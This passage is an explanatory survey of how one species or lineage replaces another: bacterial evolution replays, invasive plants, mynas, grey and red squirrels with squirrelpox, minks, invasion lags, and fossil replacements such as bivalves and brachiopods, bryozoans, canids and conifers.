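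Each new population began as an even mix of two versions of the same clone that differed only in a harmless genetic marker. When a beneficial mutation appeared in one version, that version became more common, and the speed of the shift indicated the size of the benefit. The ratio shifted earlier and more steeply in the eventual winners' populations. Their first successful mutation was worth about 1.8 percentage points more than the losers' first one, but the winners were still about 4.5 percent behind. After 883 generations, the team took one clone at random from each population and competed the winners' descendants against the losers' descendants. The winners' descendants led by 2.1 percent on average, although some still lost to some of their rivals.

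The eventual winners did not mutate faster than the eventual losers, but certain mutations helped them more. The researchers sequenced four clones from each side at the end of the replays and found 16 new mutations among the winners' descendants and 15 among the losers'. Both sides had a mutation in *topA*, a gene that affects how tightly DNA coils and therefore how active many genes are, but the losers' mutation changed a neighbouring part of the protein. By the end of the replays, six of the 20 clones descended from eventual winners had gained a mutation in *spoT*, another gene that influences many others, while none of the 20 descended from eventual losers had.

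Woods and colleagues then inserted a *spoT* mutation from the original experiment into one clone of each type. It greatly increased the eventual winner's fitness but had no significant effect on the eventual loser's. To find out why, they put the same mutation into the ancestor, either alone or with one of the two versions of the *topA* mutation. Alone, it raised fitness by about 9 percent. It helped about as much alongside the winners' *topA* mutation but gave little or no benefit alongside the losers' version, a kind of interaction geneticists call epistasis. The losers' early improvement had removed most or all of the benefit they could get from the later *spoT* mutation.

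This is strong evidence about cause, because the team changed the genes directly as well as observing them. The explanation is incomplete, though, since 14 of the 20 winner-derived clones reached the end of the replays without a *spoT* mutation, and Woods and colleagues think other interactions contributed. Because each lineage evolved without its rival, the replays also left out the risk that the eventual winners faced in the original population of dying out before they caught up. In a smaller population, the necessary mutations might have come too late.

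A less fit lineage often improves faster than a fitter one. Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*, describe a general pattern across several microbes in which fitter genotypes have less capacity to adapt further. But if two lineages face the same diminishing returns, the one behind only narrows the gap. To overtake its rival, it needs another advantage, such as a route to improvement that is no longer open to the rival.

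A higher mutation rate can also provide the extra speed. The BEACON Center, an evolution research centre, describes bacteria with faulty DNA repair that accumulate mutations 10 to 100 times faster than their ancestors. Most of the extra mutations don't help, and some do harm, but these bacteria can win if they acquire rare, highly beneficial mutations first.

Current fitness at generation 500 would therefore have been a poor guide to which lineage would win. How fast each lineage was improving would have been more informative, but the eventual winners were still behind even after the first successful mutation.

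### A native plant and its American relative

*Xanthium strumarium*, a cocklebur native to Europe and Asia, has declined across much of Europe since its American relative *Xanthium orientale* arrived. Botanists collected the last known Italian specimen in 1973. In *Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale L. as a possible cause*, Manzo, Epifanio and colleagues (2025) tested whether the American plant could be responsible. In 2022 they sowed 15 three-litre pots with one native plant, 15 with two, and 20 with one plant of each species, and moved the pots to a botanical garden in Göttingen, Germany. They repeated the experiment in 2023 with transplanted seedlings.

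The pots with two natives are essential because any second plant takes water, nutrients and light. The table shows how much a native plant lost compared with one growing alone.

| Loss to the native plant | Beside another native | Beside the American species |
|---|---|---|
| Dry weight, 2022 | 35% | 71% |
| Dry weight, 2023 | 31% | 70% |
| Number of burs, 2022 | 20% | 32% |
| Number of burs, 2023 | 58% | 52% |

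In both years, an American neighbour reduced the native's growth about twice as much as another native did. The effect on reproduction is less clear, since in 2023 a native neighbour reduced the number of seed-bearing burs slightly more than an American one did. Part of the American plant's advantage may come from germinating earlier, after 7.6 days on average compared with 10.1 for the native.

The researchers also watered seedlings with liquid in which they had soaked American leaves. This reduced leaf area by about 60 percent in both species, so the chemicals in the leaves gave no obvious advantage to the plant that made them.

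The experiment shows that the American species can suppress the native in a shared pot. It cannot show that competition alone would remove the native, because Manzo and colleagues measured the native's losses but not the American plant's, which leaves b unknown. Both species also grow in open places such as riverbanks, where neighbours may matter less than in a pot. In parts of central Europe, the native seems to have declined before the American plant spread. The researchers name changes in land use and the loss of migrating sheep, which carried the burs, as other possible causes.

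### Mynas, sparrows and great tits

The common myna, a bird from southern Asia, reached the Israeli village of Ram On in 2015. *Effects of the Invasive Common Myna (Acridotheres tristis) on Nest Site Competition* (Engel, Izhaki and Charter, 2025) compares nest boxes there in 2009–2010 with boxes in 2020–2021. Some boxes had 50-millimetre entrances that mynas, house sparrows and great tits could all use. Others had 28-millimetre entrances that only the tits could fit through, so these boxes were both a refuge for the tits and a comparison group.

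House sparrow nests fell from 52 in the two earlier seasons to 12 in the two later ones, although the number of large-entrance boxes barely changed. None of the 12 produced a fledgling. Great tits built more nests overall but shifted towards boxes with small entrances. Their chance of raising at least one chick fell by 36 percent in large-entrance boxes and did not change significantly in the others.

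A before-and-after comparison with a control can rule out changes that affect all boxes equally, such as a bad year for insects. The control was imperfect because tits could move from one type of box to the other. The sparrows had no protected boxes, so the study cannot separate the loss of nest sites from competition for food or other causes. Many boxes had been lost since 2010, and the researchers did not replace them until 2019, so the later sparrows were settling into new boxes.

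Engel and colleagues provided firmer evidence about the tits in a 2022 experiment. They let the tits nest behind small entrances, then widened the entrances of 26 nests and left 26 small, with cameras in all of them. Fourteen of the nests with wide entrances failed, compared with five of those with small ones. The cameras showed that mynas caused six of the 14 failures, usually by driving out the female and eating the eggs or chicks, and then built their own nests on top. Woodpeckers and a jay destroyed another six. The experiment therefore measured the effect of all larger birds, and without the cameras the researchers would have attributed too many failures to mynas. The footage also shows that the mynas attacked the tits as well as competing with them for space.

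### What small, closed settings leave out

Gause chose a tube with a single kind of habitat because natural environments contain many, and a species that loses in one may win in another. Animals could not enter or leave his tubes or Park's vials, so no newcomers could rebuild a failing population. These experiments show what happens when the losing species has nowhere else to go, and they probably overstate how often competitors disappear outside the laboratory. The yeast at the bottom of Gause's tubes and the small entrances in Ram On both show how much difference a refuge can make.

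Gause and Park also kept food and climate nearly constant. Their results show that displacement can be complete without a crisis, but not how often this happens where droughts, fires or recessions occur. The Xanthium experiment included one unplanned shock, the exceptionally dry summer of 2022. The native's burs were significantly lighter beside an American neighbour that year but not in 2023, and Manzo and colleagues suspect that better weather eased the competition. However, the neighbour reduced the number of burs more in 2023, so two summers are not enough to tell whether a shock helps the challenger.

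## Field records of invasive species and the natives they replaced

### How greys replaced reds in Britain

People introduced North American grey squirrels to Britain between 1876 and 1920. The greys spread slowly until about 1930, then greatly expanded their range over the next 15 years. They now live in almost every part of England and Wales and in much of Scotland. Red squirrels have disappeared from nearly all of mainland England and Wales and from the central belt of Scotland. In southern England they survive only on Brownsea Island, Furzey Island and the Isle of Wight, according to *Conservation of genetic uniqueness in remaining populations of red squirrels*.

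Competition does not fit the dates perfectly, because the reds' steep decline started in the 1920s, before the greys spread fastest. *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels* lists the loss of woodland as another cause. People had also helped bring about the reds' peak around 1900 by restocking Scotland with reds from England and Scandinavia from the 1770s to the 1870s. Disease may also have contributed early on, since *Detection of squirrel poxvirus by nested and real-time PCR* dates the first recorded epidemics of a pox-like illness in reds to the 1900s.

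Grey squirrels do not seem to drive red squirrels away by force, and direct encounters are rare even where the two species share woods. Greys get more out of the available food, partly because they are better at digesting acorns, which contain toxins. Where greys are present, young reds grow more slowly and fewer of them survive. Reds have lasted longer in woods with many conifers, such as Kielder Forest in northern England.

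Philip Cox and Peter Watson looked for another feeding advantage in *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels*. They built computer models of one red and one grey skull and simulated biting. The grey's bite was about a third stronger, at 33 newtons against 25 at the front teeth, and its skull deformed less. The extra force came from bigger muscles, since the leverage of the two jaws was almost identical. One skull of each species is a tiny sample, and the grey skull was small for its species, so the typical difference in size is larger. The models also cannot show how much a stronger bite helps a squirrel foraging in a wood.

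### What the virus adds

Squirrelpox causes sores around a red squirrel's eyes, nose and mouth and usually kills it, while infected grey squirrels rarely show symptoms. *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* cites a modelling result that greys replace reds up to 25 times faster where they carry the virus. At that maximum, greys that replace the reds in a wood in four years with the virus would take a century without it.

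Field data suggest that squirrelpox had a large effect on red squirrels. Chantrey, Dale and colleagues (2014) note in *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox* that models that included only competition could not explain how quickly the reds vanished from Norfolk. They add that modellers have generally assumed that the virus kills every red it infects, which is not quite true.

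Chantrey and colleagues studied red squirrels before, during and after an outbreak on the Merseyside coast, one of the species' last strongholds in England. Volunteers counted squirrels along fixed routes every March and October for about a decade, and the team examined 448 dead reds. The population was roughly stable until autumn 2007, then fell by 87 percent by March 2009. The number of infected carcasses rose from about six a year to more than 70 during the crash, then dropped to three.

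In the team's statistical analysis, red squirrel numbers fell about six months after squirrelpox cases rose. Greys probably started the outbreak, but reds then infected each other, because a sick red sheds far more virus than a grey. The density of greys had no detectable effect on the number of reds. But this was a weak test of competition, because six of the eight areas had no greys, and conifers and a culling programme kept grey numbers low in the other two.

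By the end of the study, the reds had returned to roughly their earlier numbers. Chantrey and colleagues think reds can recover like this only if people keep greys from moving in after the epidemic. The reds lost almost nine-tenths of their population but were not displaced, because greys did not take over the empty woods. Some reds also survived infection. The team estimated that about 8 percent of exposed animals did, but that figure depends on a long calculation from five survivors with antibodies at one site.

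*An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* describes an outbreak in north Wales during which grey squirrels were present. Of 23 red squirrels marked in June 2020, the researchers caught nine in October and knew of only four still alive the following March. Some of the missing animals may have moved to woods where the researchers could not set traps. A 2017 outbreak in the same area had caused no obvious decline.

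Mainland Europe has no squirrelpox, but grey squirrels are also displacing reds in Italy, so Italy comes closest to a test of competition alone. However, greys there pass a parasitic worm to reds, and infected reds survive less well than uninfected ones, so the Italian case does not show that greys can displace reds without any disease.

### How people and pine martens have reversed the process

On the Welsh island of Anglesey, conservationists eradicated the grey squirrels and released extra red squirrels to build up the small remaining population. The island now has the largest red population in Wales. In 2009, reds from Anglesey crossed the narrow strait to the mainland and recolonised woods where the species had died out. Unlike the native plants of the Garry oak meadows, the reds could return once their competitor was gone, because a source of new animals was close by. Keeping greys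 off the island takes continued effort, and trappers removed eight between 2015 and 2021.

A native predator has had a similar effect in parts of Scotland. The pine marten, a relative of the weasel, is recovering there after long persecution by people. In *The enemy of my enemy is my friend*, Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) compared the Highlands, which martens had recolonised more than 45 years earlier, with central Scotland (8 to 14 years) and the Borders (less than five years). They put out 223 feeding boxes with glue strips under the lids to collect hair. DNA from the hair identified 42 martens, which let the team estimate how heavily martens used the area around each box.

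Grey squirrels were much less likely to live where pine martens were more active, and red squirrels indirectly benefited. Culling is unlikely to explain the difference, because it removed at most about five greys per square kilometre a year, in woods that can hold more than 50. Sheehy and colleagues had expected greys to suffer more than reds because greys have no similar predator in their native range.

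This is still a correlation, and an earlier claim about a recovering predator shows the risk of inferring a cause from one. American mink, which are invasive in Britain, became scarcer in the late 1980s and early 1990s as native otters returned, and researchers suggested that the otters were outcompeting them. But according to *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control*, the mink's decline was short-lived and also occurred where otters had always been abundant. The evidence on martens is stronger because a second field study, *Habitat mediates coevolved but not novel species interactions*, also found that they suppress grey squirrels, whatever the type of woodland, but it found that in commercial conifer plantations they made red squirrels less likely to be present too.

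Roberts and Heesterbeek's model gives a rough estimate of how much pressure on greys is needed for reds to survive. In the earlier example, where the habitat could support 80 percent as many reds as greys, adding the virus drives the reds extinct where they would otherwise coexist with greys. With the virus present, the reds survive only if culling or predators reduce the number of greys the habitat can support by more than 28 percent.

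In the same model, greys win through competition alone where the habitat suits reds poorly, and the virus only speeds up the process. Where the habitat suits reds better, the virus determines whether they survive. Britain is therefore only partly a case of displacement without conflict, because competition gives greys an advantage but disease accounts for most of the speed and some of the outcome. Despite the worm, the Italian declines are a better example.

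### Two minks with nearly the same diet

Squirrels are unusually easy to study because the virus leaves visible sores and infected carcasses. Competition for food leaves much less evidence. Ecologists look for signs such as a native species switching to poorer food when a competitor arrives.

In *High Trophic Niche Overlap between a Native and Invasive Mink*, García, Sanpera and colleagues (2020) looked for this switch in northern Spain, where the American mink is spreading into the range of the critically endangered European mink. They analysed hair from 44 European and 85 American mink, because the proportions of different forms of carbon and nitrogen in hair reflect what an animal has eaten over an extended period. Some of the European mink came from places the American species had not reached, and others from places where both lived.

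Where the two species lived together, the core ranges of their isotope values overlapped heavily, with the shared part making up 72 percent of the European mink's range and 80 percent of the American mink's. Crayfish made up an estimated 43 percent of the European mink's diet where it lived without American mink and 29 percent where the two lived together, while the share of small mammals was 26 percent and 35 percent. These differences were not statistically significant, because the underlying isotope values varied so much between individuals.

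The study included only 19 European mink from areas shared with American mink, so it could easily have missed a real shift. *Mandible shape variation and feeding biomechanics in minks* summarises earlier work which found that European mink turned to amphibians and small mammals where American mink were present, and the study's estimates point in the same direction.

García and colleagues argue that competition is strongest when two species eat the same food and neither changes its diet, so they do not conclude that the American mink is harmless. Their argument is plausible if food is scarce, but the study did not measure how much food was available or whether the European mink were thinner or raised fewer young. Other researchers have reported American mink pushing European mink out of parts of their range. A native species can evidently lose territory without first changing its diet, so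 a stable diet does not reliably show that the species is safe.

### Slow starts and short-lived booms

Grey squirrels had been in Britain for about half a century before they spread rapidly. Many invaders go through a similar lag, and Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues (2020) warn in *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* that harm often becomes apparent only once an invader is widespread. Ecologists often assume that lags of more than 50 years are common in plants. An analysis of woody plants introduced to Europe found average lags of 131 years for shrubs and 170 years for trees.

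Some of these lags may reflect infrequent surveys, which could be decades apart. The European figures measure the time from a plant's first appearance on planting lists to botanists' first record of it growing wild. Daehler (2009), in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, used much better records. From 1919, the botanist Harold Lyon directed the planting of hundreds of foreign species in a Hawaiian valley, hoping to restore its forest. He and a colleague searched for escaped seedlings and reported on them every year until 1950, and staff at the site continued observing afterward.

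Twenty-three of the species planted there became pests. The 21 woody species took an average of 14 years to start spreading, and the two herbaceous species took an average of five. The longest lag was 22 years, even though the records covered 89 years. Much of the delay was the time the plants needed to mature.

The Hawaiian lags may be short for other reasons too. Plants grow all year in the tropics, and Lyon's plants were next to suitable wild land, whereas many European introductions began in city gardens. Daehler also measured the time until the first seedlings escaped, which can happen long before a plant is common enough to displace anything.

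A slow start can also be an ordinary feature of exponential growth. In *Population growth lags in introduced species*, Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish this from a true delay by comparing the growth of 36 populations of introduced deer, sheep and other hoofed mammals with the fastest growth each population's breeding biology would allow. Reindeer on St Matthew Island in Alaska went from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.5 years, which is close to the maximum. One population of sika deer in the United States took 42 years to grow from 5 to 300, doubling only every seven years.

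By this test, 17 of the 36 populations had a prolonged lag, and none of the factors the team examined, including climate and competitors, predicted which ones. But 28 of the source studies gave only a starting number and one later count. With two counts, researchers cannot tell a population that stalled and then grew quickly from one that grew slowly throughout, so the 17 cases are better evidence of slow growth than of sudden change.

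A crisis sometimes ends the lag before an introduced species spreads. Kelly and colleagues describe the heath banksia, a fire-adapted Australian shrub that stayed rare in South Africa for more than 40 years, until several fires caused it to increase rapidly.

Rapid growth does not guarantee a lasting takeover. Ecologists call a steep rise followed by a steep fall "boom and bust", and they disagree about how often it happens after an invasion. *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* (Oro and Tirabassi, 2026) examined 40 years of counts of 47 waterbird species in 53 Spanish wetlands. Booms and busts occurred in more than 75 percent of the cases it classified, and only about 20 percent of all colonisations lasted.

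These birds were native species returning to restored wetlands, so the percentages may not apply to foreign invaders. The definition was also broad, counting any series whose average level rose to a peak and then fell, even if only modestly. The low survival rate is still informative because observers visited the wetlands almost daily in the breeding season and recorded the failures, which most lists of invasions omit. A challenger's eventual share may be smaller than its rapid early growth suggests, but even a brief boom could do lasting damage if the incumbent has no way to return.

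### How often competition alone removes a native species

The best count of extinctions by mechanism is for birds. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues, 2012) lists 279 species and subspecies that have died out, or very probably have, since 1500. Invasive species contributed to 152 of these losses, through predation in 117 cases, habitat damage in 31, disease in 29 and competition in 6. These figures add up to more than 152 because an invader can harm a bird in several ways.

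Competition was involved in only about 4 percent of the bird extinctions linked to invaders, and it may not have acted alone in any of them. But the count is biased toward mechanisms that work quickly and are easy to recognise. It covers only completed extinctions, and for some older cases Szabo and colleagues had to infer the cause from what was harming other birds in the same place. Almost 80 percent of the extinct species lived on oceanic islands, where many birds had never encountered predatory mammals. A count like this would also leave out British red squirrels, because the species still lives across much of Europe and Asia.

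Plants rarely eat each other, so they provide a better test of competition, and there are no recorded cases of introduced plants driving a native plant completely extinct. Sceptics take this as evidence that introduced plants are not a serious threat, and add that they often increase the total number of species in an area. Downey and Richardson reply that the losses are slow and still to come. Besides the extinction debt described earlier, they point to dormant seeds, which in some species may survive in the soil for more than 400 years, so a plant can disappear from view long before it is extinct.

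At a New Zealand site invaded by the climbing plant *Clematis vitalba*, researchers found that 24 percent of the native plant species had disappeared within 26 years. The losses included 37 percent of the herbaceous species but none of the tall trees, which may live too long to show an effect in that time.

On this evidence, competition alone has rarely, if ever, wiped out an entire species. It more often removes a native from part of its range, as grey squirrels seem largely to have done to red squirrels in Italy. The counts by mechanism cover only extinctions, so they don't show how often these regional losses happen. Even regional losses usually have other contributing causes, such as a parasite or a change in habitat.

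The most abrupt loss in these records, the 87 percent fall on Merseyside, came from disease. Competition usually takes decades, but it may also cause sudden local losses. Downey and Richardson describe surveys of the creeping plant *Tradescantia fluminensis* in New Zealand, where the number of native species dropped abruptly once the invader exceeded about 0.75 cubic metres per four-square-metre plot. In Australia, ferns began to disappear once the shrub *Lantana camara* covered 30 percent of the ground, while native trees and shrubs showed no such threshold. If an invader spreads steadily through a wood, some natives could show little change for years and then decline quickly, without any outside shock. But these surveys mostly compared places with different amounts of the invader, so they show how much of it natives can tolerate, not how many years the decline takes.

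## Fossil evidence on how long-established groups were replaced

Grey squirrels took over most of England and Wales in about a century, but the replacement of a whole group of related species usually takes millions of years, and only fossils record it. Palaeontologists have long disagreed about how often competition is the cause. Raup (1995), in *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*, contrasts the views of Charles Darwin and the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson. Darwin thought that most species died out because better competitors beat them. Simpson argued in 1944 that a dominant group usually died out first and left its place empty. Ichthyosaurs, for example, disappeared millions of years before whales replaced them.

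A group can shrink because its species die out faster or because it produces new species more slowly. Palaeontologists call these two rates extinction and origination, and knowing which one changed often helps identify the cause.

### Three patterns and what would refute them

In a "double wedge", one group shrinks as another grows. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, points out that looking for this pattern is better for ruling competition out than for proving it. If the incumbent group was already declining before the challenger arrived, the challenger cannot have started the decline. But even a perfect double wedge could arise because a change in climate harmed one group and helped the other. To make a case for competition, researchers must at least show that the two groups lived in the same places and used the same resources. Liow and Quental (2025), in *Biotic interactions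 and their consequences for macroevolution*, note that most large-scale studies lack the data to check this.

In the second pattern, the incumbent group holds steady until a mass extinction removes most of it, and the challenger expands only afterwards. A long decline before the extinction, or a challenger already diversifying strongly, would refute this. Dinosaurs and mammals fit the pattern well. Raup reports that dinosaurs now appear to have kept their full diversity up to the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago. In one count from western North America, all 22 dinosaur genera (groups of closely related species) then died out, compared with 8 of 24 mammal genera.

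The third pattern is incumbency advantage on an evolutionary scale, in which the established group holds newcomers back. A challenger that diversified freely while the incumbents were thriving, or that gained nothing when they disappeared, would be evidence against this. Mammals fit this pattern too, since they lived alongside dinosaurs for much of the dinosaurs' history without becoming prominent. Incumbency would explain why the catastrophe mattered so much to them. Jablonski adds that rapid diversification has often followed mass extinctions, which suggests but does not prove that existing species had been keeping others in check.

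### How vacancies can let a better-equipped group take over

Rosenzweig and McCord (1991), in *Incumbent replacement*, proposed a mechanism that combines Darwin's idea of better competitors with Simpson's idea of empty places. First, one group evolves a "key adaptation", which improves some function with less harm to other functions than before. The new group's species may still be unable to push out established ones. But species of the old group occasionally die out for other reasons, and each extinction leaves a vacancy. Either group can produce a new species to fill it, and the group with the key adaptation does so more often. After many vacancies, the old group is gone, though the new group may never have pushed out any of its species directly.

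Rosenzweig and McCord applied this to turtles. Early turtles had straight necks, while later ones could bend their necks and protect their heads inside their shells. Turtles with flexible necks replaced the straight-necked ones four or five times, as early as the Cretaceous in Eurasia and as recently as the last ice ages in mainland Australia. The newer turtles folded their necks sideways in the southern continents and bent them into an S in the north. Each replacement took millions of years, though much of the one in North America happened in a burst during and just after a mass extinction.

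The hypothesis explains this burst, because the new group can expand only as fast as vacancies appear. Suppose species last four million years on average, which is Raup's estimate for marine animals, and a species with the key adaptation is twice as likely as one without it to produce the successor. The new group then takes about 26 million years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the species. If a mass extinction kills 76 percent of species, as at the end of the Cretaceous, and hits both groups equally hard, a group that held 10 percent beforehand will hold about 27 percent once the survivors have filled the gaps. Ordinary turnover would take almost six million years to produce the same gain, so in this example the mass extinction speeds up a replacement that would have happened anyway.

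Similar outcomes in several regions make pure luck an unlikely explanation for the turtle replacement, but they don't establish that the newcomers took over by filling vacancies. A stricter test would compare the old group's origination and extinction rates. If newcomers only fill vacancies, the old group's origination rate should fall while its extinction rate stays about the same. If newcomers push the old group out, its extinction rate should rise too.

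### Brachiopods and bivalves

Brachiopods and bivalves (clams, mussels and their relatives) both have two shells, and many live and feed in similar ways on the seabed. Brachiopods were highly diverse until the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, which killed an estimated 96 percent of species. Bivalves are far more diverse today, and their replacement of brachiopods became a textbook example of a better competitor winning.

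In 1980, Stephen Jay Gould and C. Bradford Calloway challenged the explanation that clams gradually outcompeted brachiopods. They argued that the diversity of the two groups had changed in similar ways before the end-Permian extinction, which then reset the level of diversity from which each group started.

Jack Sepkoski defended competition as the explanation with a coupled logistic model, which adapts the equations of population ecology to count genera instead of individuals. In the model, an increase in bivalve genera reduces the net growth in the number of brachiopod genera. Jablonski notes that when Sepkoski modelled the wider shift to modern marine animals, the Permian extinction accelerated the change but was not necessary for it. For brachiopods and bivalves, the model works only if brachiopod diversity was already falling well before the extinction and bivalve diversification slowed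 towards the present.

*Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods* (Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues, 2023) analyses about 332,000 fossil records from nearly 6,000 genera. Its method estimates when each genus appeared and disappeared, allowing for gaps in preservation. The paper finds that brachiopod diversity was still high in the Permian and that bivalve diversity has risen rapidly over the last 66 million years.

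During the mass extinction, the extinction rate of brachiopods was almost double that of bivalves, and several major brachiopod groups died out. When Guo and colleagues looked only at the groups that survived or arose later, they found no strong long-term decline. By the Middle to Late Jurassic, roughly 90 million years after the extinction, these groups had regained their Permian diversity. Bivalves evidently did not prevent this recovery, which also counts against the idea that bivalves took over the vacant places and then kept brachiopods out.

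Liow and colleagues reported in 2015 that bivalves and brachiopods affected each other. They found that bivalve extinction helped predict brachiopod origination, which could mean that bivalve losses made room for brachiopods. Guo and colleagues object that brachiopod extinction also predicted brachiopod origination, so a catastrophe that hit both groups could have caused the link.

Their own analysis shows how easily this can happen. Brachiopods produced fewer new genera when there were many bivalve genera, which looks like competition. But bivalves also produced fewer new genera at those times, and the relationship was prominent only just after mass extinctions. Both groups then had few genera and were rapidly producing more, so low bivalve diversity coincided with many new brachiopod genera whether or not the two groups competed.

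Bivalves may have fared better than brachiopods because they tolerated heat better. The sea became exceptionally hot after the Permian extinction. Bivalves began to recover immediately, while brachiopods did not start recovering for about two million years and diversified mainly as the water cooled.

Competition may still have mattered locally. Guo and colleagues cite cage experiments in which mussels increased the death rate of brachiopods, especially when predators were absent. Their analysis counts genera, which can hide changes in the number of animals. Bivalves were much more abundant than brachiopods soon after the extinction, so they may have taken over much of the seabed long before the gap in diversity reached its present size. Much of that gap arose because bivalves have diversified rapidly since the start of the Cretaceous, and the analysis does not explain why brachiopods did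 not keep up.

### Bryozoans that overgrow their rivals

Bryozoan fossils can show competition directly, whereas with most fossils researchers have to infer it from body shape. Bryozoans are small colonial animals that encrust rocks and shells. When two colonies meet, one may grow over the other, and fossils can preserve the result. Cheilostome colonies usually overgrow those of cyclostomes, an older dominant group.

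Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021), in *When fossil clades 'compete'*, compiled 40,190 records of fossil bryozoan species from the past 150 million years. Cheilostome species began to outnumber cyclostome species within local fossil assemblages about 85 to 75 million years ago. Cheilostomes overtook cyclostomes in number of genera worldwide about 77 to 69 million years ago. Both shifts happened before the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous.

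The team then tested whether past changes in one group's rates helped to predict changes in the other's. If cheilostomes were displacing cyclostomes, a burst of new cheilostome genera should have preceded lower origination or higher extinction among cyclostomes. In both comparisons, a model with no relationship fitted better. The clearest link was between the two extinction rates, where a model in which each rate influenced the other received 44 percent of the support, compared with 11 percent for a model with no link. The estimates suggest that high extinction in one group went with high extinction in the other, but they are too uncertain to establish the direction of the effect. Changes in the local share of species did not help to predict the worldwide rates.

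Cyclostomes never went into a sustained worldwide decline. They lost their majority mainly because cheilostomes produced new genera much faster. Cheilostomes also won most contests for space, which may have helped them produce genera faster, but Lidgard and colleagues had too few records of overgrowth to test the connection. Some cyclostomes may have avoided these contests because they reproduced or settled differently.

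### Dogs, cats and other carnivores

The best-known statistical case for active displacement comes from the dog family in North America. Two of its three subfamilies are extinct, and the third includes today's wolves and foxes. In *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids* (2015), Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues compared the family's history with changes in climate, body size and the diversity of other carnivores. Competition from distantly related carnivores with similar ways of life explained more than climate or body size. As those competitors diversified, the extinction and origination rates of the two extinct subfamilies changed.

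HeritageDaily's *Competition from the ancestors of cats drove the extinction of many species* (2015) reports that researchers concluded from more than 2,000 fossils that the arrival of cats from Asia contributed to the loss of up to 40 dog species. The surviving dog subfamily apparently escaped this effect. Tiago Quental, one of the researchers, told Agência FAPESP that its species also died out regularly but that others replaced them.

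An earlier gap in competition fits this account. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* describes a "cat gap" from about 16 million years ago, when a group of cat-like predators had disappeared and another group, the bear-dogs, was declining. Dogs faced little competition as large meat-eaters until cats arrived about 10 million years ago.

In *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation*, Graciotti, Quental and Gonçalves Neto (2025) looked more directly for shared places and resources. They estimated how much dog species overlapped in time, location, body size, and skull and tooth measurements, rather than only counting species. Early in the family's expansion, new species formed more slowly when competition was more intense, but the study found no association between competition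 and extinction. It measured competition only among dogs, so the result does not contradict the claim about cats. Applying the same measurements to cats and dogs together would test that claim more directly, though fossils still might not show whether cats caught the prey first or drove dogs away from it.

### Ferns, conifers and flowering plants

The newest large analysis covers land plants. In *Bayesian Inference of Global Land Plant Diversification Dynamics Across the Phanerozoic*, Ma, Condamine and colleagues (2026) used 39,857 fossil records from 1,629 genera to test whether origination and extinction in each major plant group followed 12 variables, including climate, the break-up of continents and the diversity of other groups.

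Between 300 and 100 million years ago, ferns and their spore-bearing relatives produced fewer new genera when gymnosperms (seed plants without flowers, such as conifers and cycads) were more diverse. The analysis gave this association a weight of 0.92, above the 0.5 threshold for support. Ma and colleagues report no matching increase in fern-group extinction, so the result resembles incumbent replacement more than active displacement.

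However, gymnosperms also produced fewer new genera when they were more diverse, and that estimated effect was larger (−7.34 versus −5.56 for the fern group). Guo and colleagues found the same kind of double association in bivalves and attributed it to recovery from mass extinctions. The plant data for this period span two mass extinctions, so the same explanation could apply. Ma and colleagues say they cannot separate competition from a shared response to the environment.

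In *The rise of angiosperms pushed conifers to decline during global cooling* (2020), Condamine, Silvestro and colleagues combined conifer fossils with evolutionary trees of living species and concluded that the rise of flowering plants best explained the decline of conifers. According to Botany One's *Flowering plants spelled the end of gymnosperm dominance*, the conifers' extinction rate rose between 110 and 100 million years ago and stayed high. This rise suggests that flowering plants actively displaced conifers. The extinction rate exceeded the rate at which conifers formed new species only within the last 66 million years, when global cooling also seems to have contributed.

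Ma and colleagues, including Condamine, tested the same hypothesis across all gymnosperms. Under it, gymnosperm extinction should be higher, or origination lower, when flowering plants were more diverse, but they found neither association. This weakens the case but doesn't refute it, because the newer study combined conifers with other gymnosperms that may have had different histories, and it had only 194 genera to separate the effects of 12 variables that often changed together.

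The timing raises another difficulty, because conifer extinction seems to have increased when flowering plants were just starting to become common. *The angiosperm radiation revisited, an ecological explanation for Darwin's 'abominable mystery'* puts flowering plants at only 5 to 20 percent of local fossil floras about 105 million years ago, some 20 million years after their main groups had appeared. Either flowering plants could harm conifers while still a minority, or the dates are too imprecise to show which change came first.

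A group's diversity is also an unreliable measure of its dominance. *The stepwise rise of angiosperm‐dominated terrestrial ecosystems* (Ding, Silvestro and colleagues, 2025) describes a Colombian site from the last few million years of the Cretaceous where flowering plants were the most diverse plants, but gymnosperms still dominated an open canopy.

### How often a crisis was needed

A mass extinction seems to have been decisive for brachiopods, and a mass extinction also accelerated the replacement of North American turtles. The bryozoan crossover and the rise in conifer extinction both began millions of years before the nearest of the five largest mass extinctions, and cats reached North America long after the last of them. So replacement, or at least the loss of a majority, did not always require a global catastrophe. Palaeontologists chose these cases because they were striking, so the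 cases cannot show how often a catastrophe was required.

Raup estimates that the five largest mass extinctions account for only about 4 percent of species extinctions in the past 600 million years. If Rosenzweig and McCord are right, most opportunities for replacement therefore arose at other times. But those times had crises too, since Raup calculates that an event killing at least 10 percent of species occurred about once every million years on average, and that extinctions clustered far more than they would by chance.

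The fossil record is usually too coarse to show whether a replacement coincided with one of these smaller events. Lidgard and colleagues divided about 150 million years into 33 intervals averaging 4.6 million years. At Raup's rate, a typical interval would contain four or five such events. Ma and colleagues estimated rates over even longer intervals, including the Early Cretaceous, which lasted about 45 million years. Researchers have studied the replacement of steam locomotives partly because it is dated much more precisely.

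The replacement of red squirrels in England and Wales would look instantaneous in the fossil record. A decline that looks gradual in that record could therefore consist of many abrupt local losses. Missing rock layers can also make a slow decline look sudden.

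## Historical data on new technologies replacing old ones

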